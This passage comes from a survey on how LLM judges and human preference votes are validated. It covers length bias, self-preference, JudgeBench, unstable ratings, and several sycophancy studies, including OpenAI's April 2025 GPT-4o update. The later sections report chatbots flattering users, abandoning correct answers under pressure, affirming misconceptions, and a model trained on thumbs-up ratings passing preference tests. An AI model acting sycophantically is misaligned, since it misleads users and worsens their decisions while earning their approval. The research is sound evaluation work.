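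How much length should count depends on the task. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 datasets, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. The labels tended to favour the wordier answer in one dataset, Nectar, but the less wordy one in another, PPE Best-of-K, so no single correction for length would suit both.

The study also found that judges often notice the same differences but weigh them differently. In one comparison of two answers about home workouts, all 19 judges found the same answer more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 over which was better. Across the whole study, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of their comparisons of separate qualities. Agreement on factual accuracy was much lower, at 64.2%, so not every disagreement is about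 priorities.

A developer can adjust how much detail counts in a judge's overall verdict instead of removing its effect altogether. Cao and colleagues left the judges' verdicts on separate qualities unchanged and used part of each dataset's labels to learn how much weight to give each quality. On the rest of the data, the judges' average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Because the method fits the weights to the labels, it will also reproduce any excessive preference for length in them.

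Another option is to state the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests leave the right length unclear, and that an explicit limit removes the ambiguity. It also found that the AlpacaEval correction was incomplete, since changing the length instructions given to one model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

Judge models differ in how strongly they favour longer answers, and an agreement rate can hide this. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judge models favoured longer answers, with Skywork the exception. Newer judges may be less affected. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench, though they caution that they used only one prompt.

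A judge may be influenced by length even when the correlation is near zero. If the longer answers in a sample are usually better, a judge that responds only to quality will choose them more often, and the correlation will be positive. A correlation of zero could then mean that the judge slightly favours short answers. The repeated-list test avoids this problem because both versions contain the same information.

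### Judges that favour their own answers

LLM judges may also favour answers that resemble their own. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other chatbots.

An LLM judge that often chooses its own answers may have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, deals with this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the answers. However, the outside judges were also LLMs, and medical experts might have ranked the answers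 differently.

The same study found a similar preference for answers from the judge's model family, meaning models from the same developer. But this calculation included the judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show that judges favour other models in their family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found modest leniency towards the same family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each chatbot gave unacceptable answers.

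Not every study finds self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for differences in quality between answers from three model families, then subtracted the preferences that all judges shared. The remaining effect was at most 0.035 of a standard deviation for any family and was not statistically significant. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task. This fits Han and Kim's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's chatbots higher than voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them lower.

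A judge can favour its own answers without changing how it ranks the chatbots. In Dubois and colleagues' comparison of three judges, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave higher win rates to other chatbots, and it still ranked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself. All three judges put the five chatbots in the same order. If chatbots are closely matched, however, a bias of a few points could change their order.

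Using many judges can reduce the influence of any one of them. Yin and colleagues had 66 language models judge one another, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with Arena's. With that many judges, each one's bias toward its own model family has little effect on the result. A bias that most models share, such as one toward long answers, would remain, and the researchers controlled for style separately.

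### Pairs with one correct answer

Researchers can avoid the question of what voters reward by using pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with answers that a program could check. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs.

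Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge cannot rely much on differences in style and cannot favour answers from its own model family. But the method makes the test harder for the model that wrote the answers, because it includes only questions that model answered unreliably. When Tan and colleagues made a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

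Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 80.9%. A judge's score was usually close to the share of questions it could answer correctly itself, but coding was an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the correct solution in only 64.3% of the pairs.

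Scores have since risen sharply. Norman and colleagues tested their judges on both JudgeBench and the MT-Bench votes in spring 2026:

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Part of the rise comes from easier scoring. The same model family, GPT-4o, scored ten points higher in Norman and colleagues' study than in 2024, apparently because they left out ties and did not require the judge to give the same verdict when the order of the two responses was swapped. They also switched off or restricted reasoning in several newer models, including GPT-5.4, which may have lowered those models' scores. Small judges still do poorly under the stricter scoring. In *VERA* (2026), the researchers trained judges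 with 8 and 14 billion parameters for the task, and these scored 57.2% and 62.1%.

The five judges in the table are within two percentage points of each other on the MT-Bench votes but 30 points apart on JudgeBench. A developer who validated them only against the votes would have had no reason to prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro to Llama 3.3 70B, even for a task where only accuracy mattered. The votes could hardly have separated them, because the labellers often disagreed and were judging more than accuracy.

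A high score on JudgeBench shows that a judge can recognise a correct answer when the two answers look alike. It does not show that the judge would choose a plain correct answer over a longer, better-formatted wrong one, because the test is designed to exclude such differences. RM-Bench and LLMBar come closer to testing this. RM-Bench includes every answer in three styles, and LLMBar pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that has misleading surface features.

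## What a preference vote measures

JudgeBench doesn't need votes because each of its questions has a correct answer. For most other requests, developers rely on the second premise of the validation argument, that people's votes measure the quality of interest. But a vote for answer A does not always mean that the rater compared the two answers and found A better. The rater may have chosen A because it looked longer, or may have had no opinion and clicked anyway.

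### Four sources of a vote

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little to do with each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this and later research to ratings of chatbots. They distinguish four sources of a rating:

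- A settled preference, which the rater would express again next week.
- A preference formed on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Other considerations might come to mind next time.
- An effect of the measurement, such as the wording of the question, the layout of the page or a misunderstanding of the task.
- No preference at all. The rater answers only because the task requires it.

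When votes conflict, the right response depends on the reason. If raters have settled but conflicting preferences, a developer might offer different users different answers. If the question was misleading, the researcher should rewrite it. Votes cast without any preference carry no information, but a preference formed on the spot carries some, since someone who chooses A 75% of the time weakly prefers A.

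Empty votes, like a metric's errors, do little harm if they are random. Suppose that 70% of voters have a preference, that 60% of these favour A, and that everyone else picks at random. A's win rate is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%

and A stays ahead. But if the voters without a preference all pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is B's, A's win rate falls to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, and B wins.

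### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable ratings are by looking in two public datasets for cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, also out of 100. A program found pairs of items with similar meanings, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

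By this measure, 36% of the 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The paper gives two very different figures for PRISM. In the main results, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were. The higher figure fits better with another result in the paper, that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs.

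The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of self-contradiction, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one request was about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other was about teenagers. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

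PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which one person scored the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and judged what lay behind each:

| Likely source | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | The chatbot returns a greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
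| Formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Effect of the measurement | 4 | The chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Real but not yet firm | 1 | The chatbot agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected cases in which people had contradicted themselves, which settled preferences would rarely produce, so these numbers do not show that most ratings reflect no preference. The classification also depends on interpretation. For example, someone who scored a greeting at 10 may have been annoyed by the rest of the conversation.

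Inconsistent raters can change the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing how much their scores varied within each type of harm with how much they varied across random requests. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They report that removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

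The 18.6% figure appears to add two counts together. An appendix reports 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips alone would be 11%.

The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the panel stricter but not necessarily more accurate. A type of harm can include both mild and severe requests, and a rater who carefully tells them apart may look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a chatbot trained on the ratings.

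Neither dataset measures how stable side-by-side votes are. Someone in a bad mood might score both answers 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. Many side-by-side choices are also between answers that clearly differ in quality, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences in those cases. The Arena votes from 2024 fit this view, since users became harder to please but, as a group, didn't change their minds about which chatbot was better.

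The problem is therefore probably worst for closely matched answers and for questions about values, such as whether a reply on a political topic is balanced or evasive. Developers can measure it by showing raters some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters do not answer from memory.

### Five ways of asking about the same chatbots

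Even attentive raters may give different results when researchers ask them in different ways. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five human evaluation methods on the same chatbots. They tested BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Facebook, against three variants: one with no minimum reply length, one that was much smaller, and one that was not trained on conversational datasets.

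In the first method, crowd workers talked to both chatbots at once and chose between two replies at every turn. In the second and third, they read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. These were either conversations with a person or conversations each chatbot had held with itself. In the last two, workers talked to a single chatbot, judged each reply and rated the whole conversation at the end. Smith and colleagues then calculated how often BlenderBot's ratings would have beaten the other chatbot's. BlenderBot's win rates for overall preference were:

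| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no conversational training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between conversations with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judgement of each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

BlenderBot's longer replies won 74% to 82% of direct comparisons, but only 55% to 58% when workers saw one chatbot at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice a difference in length more easily when the replies are next to each other. If so, a side-by-side study may exaggerate how much length matters to ordinary users, who normally see one answer at a time.

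The gap between 93% and 70% in the last column may have a different cause. Smith and colleagues think a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. But part of the gap comes from how the votes are counted. Workers preferred BlenderBot's reply in 80% of turns. The figure rises to 93% if researchers ignore the first turn, which is mostly greetings, and count the chatbot that won more turns as the winner of the whole conversation.

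Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be the better chatbot, so they treat a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. This is reasonable when the other chatbot often talks nonsense. It is less convincing when the two differ in reply length, because a method could produce a high win rate by drawing raters' attention to a difference that matters little in use.

### Counting behaviours

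Researchers can also ask raters what a chatbot did instead of how much they liked it. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 messages long. Other raters then scored whole conversations from 1 to 5, scored single replies on the same scale, compared two conversations side by side, or marked whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours. These included ignoring the user, contradicting an earlier reply and getting a fact wrong.

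When a second person repeated part of the work, the two raters agreed more about most behaviours than about most scores or side-by-side choices. Counts of behaviours also separated the chatbots better. Four chatbots form six pairs, and the number of pairs with a statistically significant difference was:

| What raters judged | Pairs separated |
|---|---|
| Overall quality, side by side | 1 of 6 |
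| Overall quality, whole conversation | 1 of 6 |
| Overall quality, each reply | 4 of 6 |
| Self-contradictions | 5 of 6 |
| Factual errors | 6 of 6 |

The methods used the same number of conversations but produced different numbers of judgements. A rater who marks every reply produces about fifteen labels per conversation, while a side-by-side choice produces one label for two conversations. Marking the behaviours also took longer, with a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 4.4 minutes for side-by-side choices and 2.8 for overall scores.

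Counts of behaviours don't show which chatbot is better, because some behaviours, such as changing the subject, may be welcome or annoying depending on the conversation. Finch and colleagues therefore still recommend overall scores as the most cost-effective measure of general quality, with counts added to show where a chatbot is strong or weak.

### Repeatable ratings

Human ratings can be consistent. The method in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) gave almost the same result in two runs. Each crowd worker talked to six chatbots about topics they chose, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements about each conversation. The researchers adjusted each worker's ratings for that worker's average and spread, because some workers rate more strictly than others.

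One of the six chatbots was a decoy that gave random replies with some words scrambled. Ji and colleagues excluded every worker whose ratings did not clearly place it below the others, which removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The average scores of the ten real chatbots in the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969.

Individual workers agreed much less. The correlation between two workers' ratings of the same set of chatbots was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removed most of these differences, just as it removes a metric's random errors.

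But repeatable ratings do not necessarily measure the right thing. The seven statements covered whether the chatbot was robotic, interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive and on topic, but not whether it was accurate. A chatbot that invented facts in a fluent and entertaining way could score highly in both runs without lowering the correlation between them. The trap does not help either, because a worker who recognises scrambled replies may still be unable to spot a plausible mistake.

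Raters can also consistently judge a different quality from the one the researcher had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may give the same verdict every time, so repeating the question will not reveal the misunderstanding. Researchers have to interview raters about how they understood the question or compare how different groups respond. Even when everyone understands the question, raters may consistently prefer something undesirable, such as flattery.

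### Several judgements in one vote

Ji and colleagues calculated a chatbot's overall score as the average of its seven ratings. One of their ten chatbots, a neural network with a separate memory, came fourth overall, but first for avoiding repetition and seventh for staying on topic. Because the separate ratings are available, a developer who cares mainly about staying on topic can rank it lower.

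A side-by-side study with a single question records only the combined verdict. The separate judgements behind it can favour different answers, as Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found in *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026). They paired LLM-written answers with answers to the same questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. For each pair, 100 people said which answer seemed more likely to come from a human and which they would rather like or endorse.

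Raters chose which of two answers they preferred and which seemed more human. Across 134 comparisons, they judged the LLM's answer less human in 93.3% but preferred it in 60.4%. The two choices differed in 57% of comparisons, so a metric that predicted the preferences perfectly would be worse than a coin toss at finding the more human-sounding answer. Zhang and colleagues caution that raters answered both questions on the same screen, so the first question may have influenced responses to the second. Using a separate group of raters for each question would avoid this.

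Upvotes on the three websites are another kind of vote. When four LLM judges tried to predict which of several real answers to a question had received more upvotes, their average rank correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. Upvotes also depend on how many people see an answer, so the judges may have judged quality correctly even though they predicted upvotes poorly. A developer who wants to predict upvotes needs to validate the metric against upvotes, since a metric that agrees with side-by-side votes may not predict them.

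### Expectations about the model

What people have heard about a model can still affect their ratings after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each read a page introducing a model, then worked with one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the other way round.

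Before using the model, participants who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. Both groups then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Their views became more realistic as they worked, but the gap did not close completely.

The quality of the finished work rose with the model's real capability and showed no statistically significant relation to the description. Quality also did not predict how participants' impressions changed. Impressions improved when the model had met participants' expectations and when they had become more confident in working with it.

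The study found no link between quality and impressions, but it could easily have missed a modest one because its measure of quality was noisy. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The effect of the description does not depend on these scores, because the researchers assigned the descriptions themselves.

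Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including data from public leaderboards, partly measures how well a company has managed expectations. Their experiment applies most directly to satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up buttons inside a product, where users know the model's name. It applies less to Arena's anonymous votes, unless voters can guess the names from the style of the answers. When researchers cannot hide the name, Morabito and colleagues recommend asking people beforehand what they expect and accounting for it in the analysis.

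### Errors that raters miss

Raters can only vote on what they notice. In the study by Finch and colleagues, the chatbots differed clearly in how often they got facts wrong, but these errors poorly predicted the quality ratings given by the students who had held the conversations. Common-sense errors, which anyone can recognise, were among the best predictors. The students may have overlooked the factual errors or thought them unimportant. Some chatbots also rarely made factual errors, which makes any effect on the ratings harder to detect.

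In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's explanation helps readers find its mistakes. They used 40 competition problems in mathematics, half of which a language model had answered wrongly. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading judged whether the answers were correct. Each saw eight problems with only the final answer and eight others with the model's explanation as well.

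The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that explanations are harmful. It does make a large benefit unlikely for readers who can solve such problems themselves.

Explanations seemed to help more when the judge had not worked through the problem. LLM judges that had to respond immediately were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the final answer and 84.8% when they also saw the explanation. Judges that could reason first reached 85.0% without any explanation. The 55.0% figure is unusually low because Zhu and colleagues deliberately filled half of the sample with problems on which these immediate verdicts were wrong, so some of the improvement would have appeared on any second attempt.

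These students had relevant training and only had to decide whether an answer was correct, yet they were wrong about one time in six. An Arena user who asks about an unfamiliar subject has no such training and is not told to check anything. If the user cannot recognise an error in one answer, the vote will depend on the other differences between the two. Researchers who want votes on accuracy need raters who know the subject, or must give raters a reference solution and enough time to use it.

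Training a chatbot on preferences may make its errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1, a small open model, at successive stages of its training. They collected its wrong answers to school mathematics problems that had fooled LLM judges who saw only the answer. When the judges also saw the model's explanations, they recognised 72% of these answers as wrong before the preference training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the wrong explanations more fluent and convincing. But the model also made fewer mistakes after the training, and the remaining ones may have been on problems where errors are harder to see.

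## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

Users sometimes vote carefully and consistently for answers that do them no good. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may sincerely prefer the chatbot that takes their side. If a metric also scores that chatbot's answer higher, the agreement rate stays high even though such votes fail premise 2, which requires votes to measure the quality of interest.

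Sycophancy is the best-documented fault of this kind. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them when it should be accurate or offer useful criticism. It may praise weak work, accept a one-sided account of a quarrel or drop a correct answer when the user objects. A chatbot that changes its answer may also be right to do so, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between models giving up correct answers under pressure and giving up wrong ones.

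Adding more raters cannot reveal that users prefer answers that do not serve them, just as it cannot correct a mistake that most people make. Suppose that a new version of a chatbot agrees with users more readily, that 60% of all users prefer it, and that it leaves most of them worse off. Ten thousand votes would give a more precise estimate of its win rate than a hundred, but neither sample would show how many users the new version harms. Asking the same people twice would not help either, because their votes are stable.

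### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update, because the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of review that came before the release:

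| Review | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Impressions of OpenAI's own specialists after long use | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No separate result given |
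| A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their responses with those of users who have the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests therefore included a side-by-side study in which real users asked their own questions. The offline evaluations had similar results.

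The offline evaluations and the A/B tests agreed, but neither measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behaviour. The A/B tests recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. The safety evaluations focused mainly on users who meant harm, but the people at risk here were users who brought the chatbot their own doubts and anger. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not made this research part of its release process.

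Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. Sycophancy had come up in earlier discussions of GPT-4o, but the testers did not name it as a problem with this update, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

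The training may have made the A/B tests less informative, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B tests, so the preference for the new version may have been slight. It may not have lasted either. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and user feedback was among the signals it watched in the two days before it changed course. The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass preference tests, but weaker evidence that users would have kept preferring it.

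Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests, explain known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. The sycophancy evaluations address the gap most directly because they measure something the old reviews did not. Volunteers would help if they could describe what the model did, but just counting how many liked it would have the same weakness as the A/B tests.

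### What people like and how well they do

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) later varied sycophancy deliberately by using instructions to create four personas from one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective persona had to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and criticised only gently, while the hard-sycophantic persona put agreement before accuracy.

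They first tested the personas without human participants:

| Persona | General knowledge, no pressure | Factual accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first column shows that the instructions barely changed the model's knowledge. The second column comes from a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer to a factual question. For the third, Naveed and Fain gave the model each side's version of the same personal conflict and counted how often it told both people they had done nothing wrong.

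Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, including a ban on single-use plastics and a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect than each of the other three and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower on satisfaction. They also rated it 0.5 points lower on trust than the baseline. The baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic persona. A developer who chose by satisfaction ratings would have rejected the persona that best withstood pressure, and would have had little reason to prefer the baseline to a sycophantic persona that was 51 points less accurate under pressure.

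This does not mean that participants preferred wrong answers, because they discussed questions of opinion and had no chance to see the model abandon a correct answer. The accuracy figures come from separate conversations about facts. The instructions also changed the personas' tone as well as their readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed. If so, a developer could make it more tactful without making it less accurate.

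A second study with 198 other people tested whether the personas affected what users produced. Participants wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from their assigned persona. GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with the persona hidden. Emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. Adjusted for the first draft, the final emails of the objective persona's users scored 0.03 points higher than those of the baseline's users, with a margin of error of about 0.15.

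A large difference is therefore unlikely for emails like these, though frank criticism may matter more in harder tasks. The objective persona's resistance to pressure is valuable when a user is wrong about a fact, but it did not measurably improve the emails. Benchmark accuracy, like user approval, is only indirect evidence that an assistant helps people.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, controlled tone more closely by giving their assistants the same instructions on tone, format and conversational style. The assistants differed in how they responded to the user's views. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and had short conversations with three unlabelled assistants: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would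 most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to give as a reason that it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. A metric that predicted these choices would therefore partly predict which assistant made people feel understood, which may be what a developer of a companion app wants but does not measure how good the advice is.

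In another experiment, the same team assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group without one, and those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it over three weeks. The sycophantic assistant's users consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral assistant's users did, so its appeal lasted beyond the first impression. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, but helpfulness ratings collected after each conversation would not have shown it.

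*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a larger gap between approval and outcome in hypothetical conflicts between people. Sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.63 points and their willingness to use the system again by 0.82, but lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34.

These outcomes are still self-reported. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured performance directly. They asked 24 undergraduates, all novices in machine learning, to fix two faulty programs that trained models to make predictions. Each program contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each, one that affirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them.

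The researchers scored each repaired model on unseen data, using a scale where 0% was the original program's performance and 100% was that of a version with all the errors fixed. Students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. Yet their ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the poor advice.

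With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. The set-up also exaggerated the contrast between the chatbots, because a separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions for the chatbots, and the researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories. Ordinary chatbots will rarely mislead people this effectively. But the large gap in performance shows that a general helpfulness rating may reveal little about how much a chatbot helped someone.

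On more specific questions, students rated the corrective chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, and more often believed their program had improved after using it. Asking what a chatbot did, or how the task went, may therefore reveal a difference that a question about liking misses. Similarly, in the study by Finch and colleagues, counts of behaviours separated chatbots better than overall scores did.

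### Evidence that votes do not simply reward flattery

Many researchers trace sycophancy to human votes. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes earlier work in which people, and models trained on their votes, often preferred a sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which training then strengthens the tendency. If voters generally preferred sycophantic answers, every metric validated against their votes would be suspect.

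Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and less uniform pattern. They used an LLM to grade answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and to label the claim itself as, for example, valid, contested or invalid. The LLM's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgement of three people on 275 of 299 answers (92%).

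They applied it to Arena votes and two other sets of human preferences. For HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries and aimed to capture differences in values. In the table, a gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

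| | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

In about half of the Arena comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time (28.4/48.2). A metric based only on agreeableness would therefore predict Arena votes poorly. Some of its correct predictions would also be justified, because when a user states a true fact, an answer that confirms it should usually beat one that disputes it.

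The average hides the cases that matter most here, in which users make invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer far more often than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment's annotators showed no such preference. The exact figures are uncertain, since a group with only about 100 comparisons could have a margin of error of 13 points. Still, the contrast suggests that using a different kind of rater may reveal problems that adding more raters of the same kind cannot. Arena users had made the claims themselves and may have wanted support. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the difference in raters may not explain the whole contrast.

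An LLM judge can also reward agreement because of its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When they trained a small model on 20 such schemes, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for schemes that favoured the opposite values. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. But a developer who asks a judge to favour "supportive" answers, then validates it against voters who like support, could find that the judge closely matches the voters because both favour sycophantic answers.

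Users do not always want more flattery, and it does not always make advice harmful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), about 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

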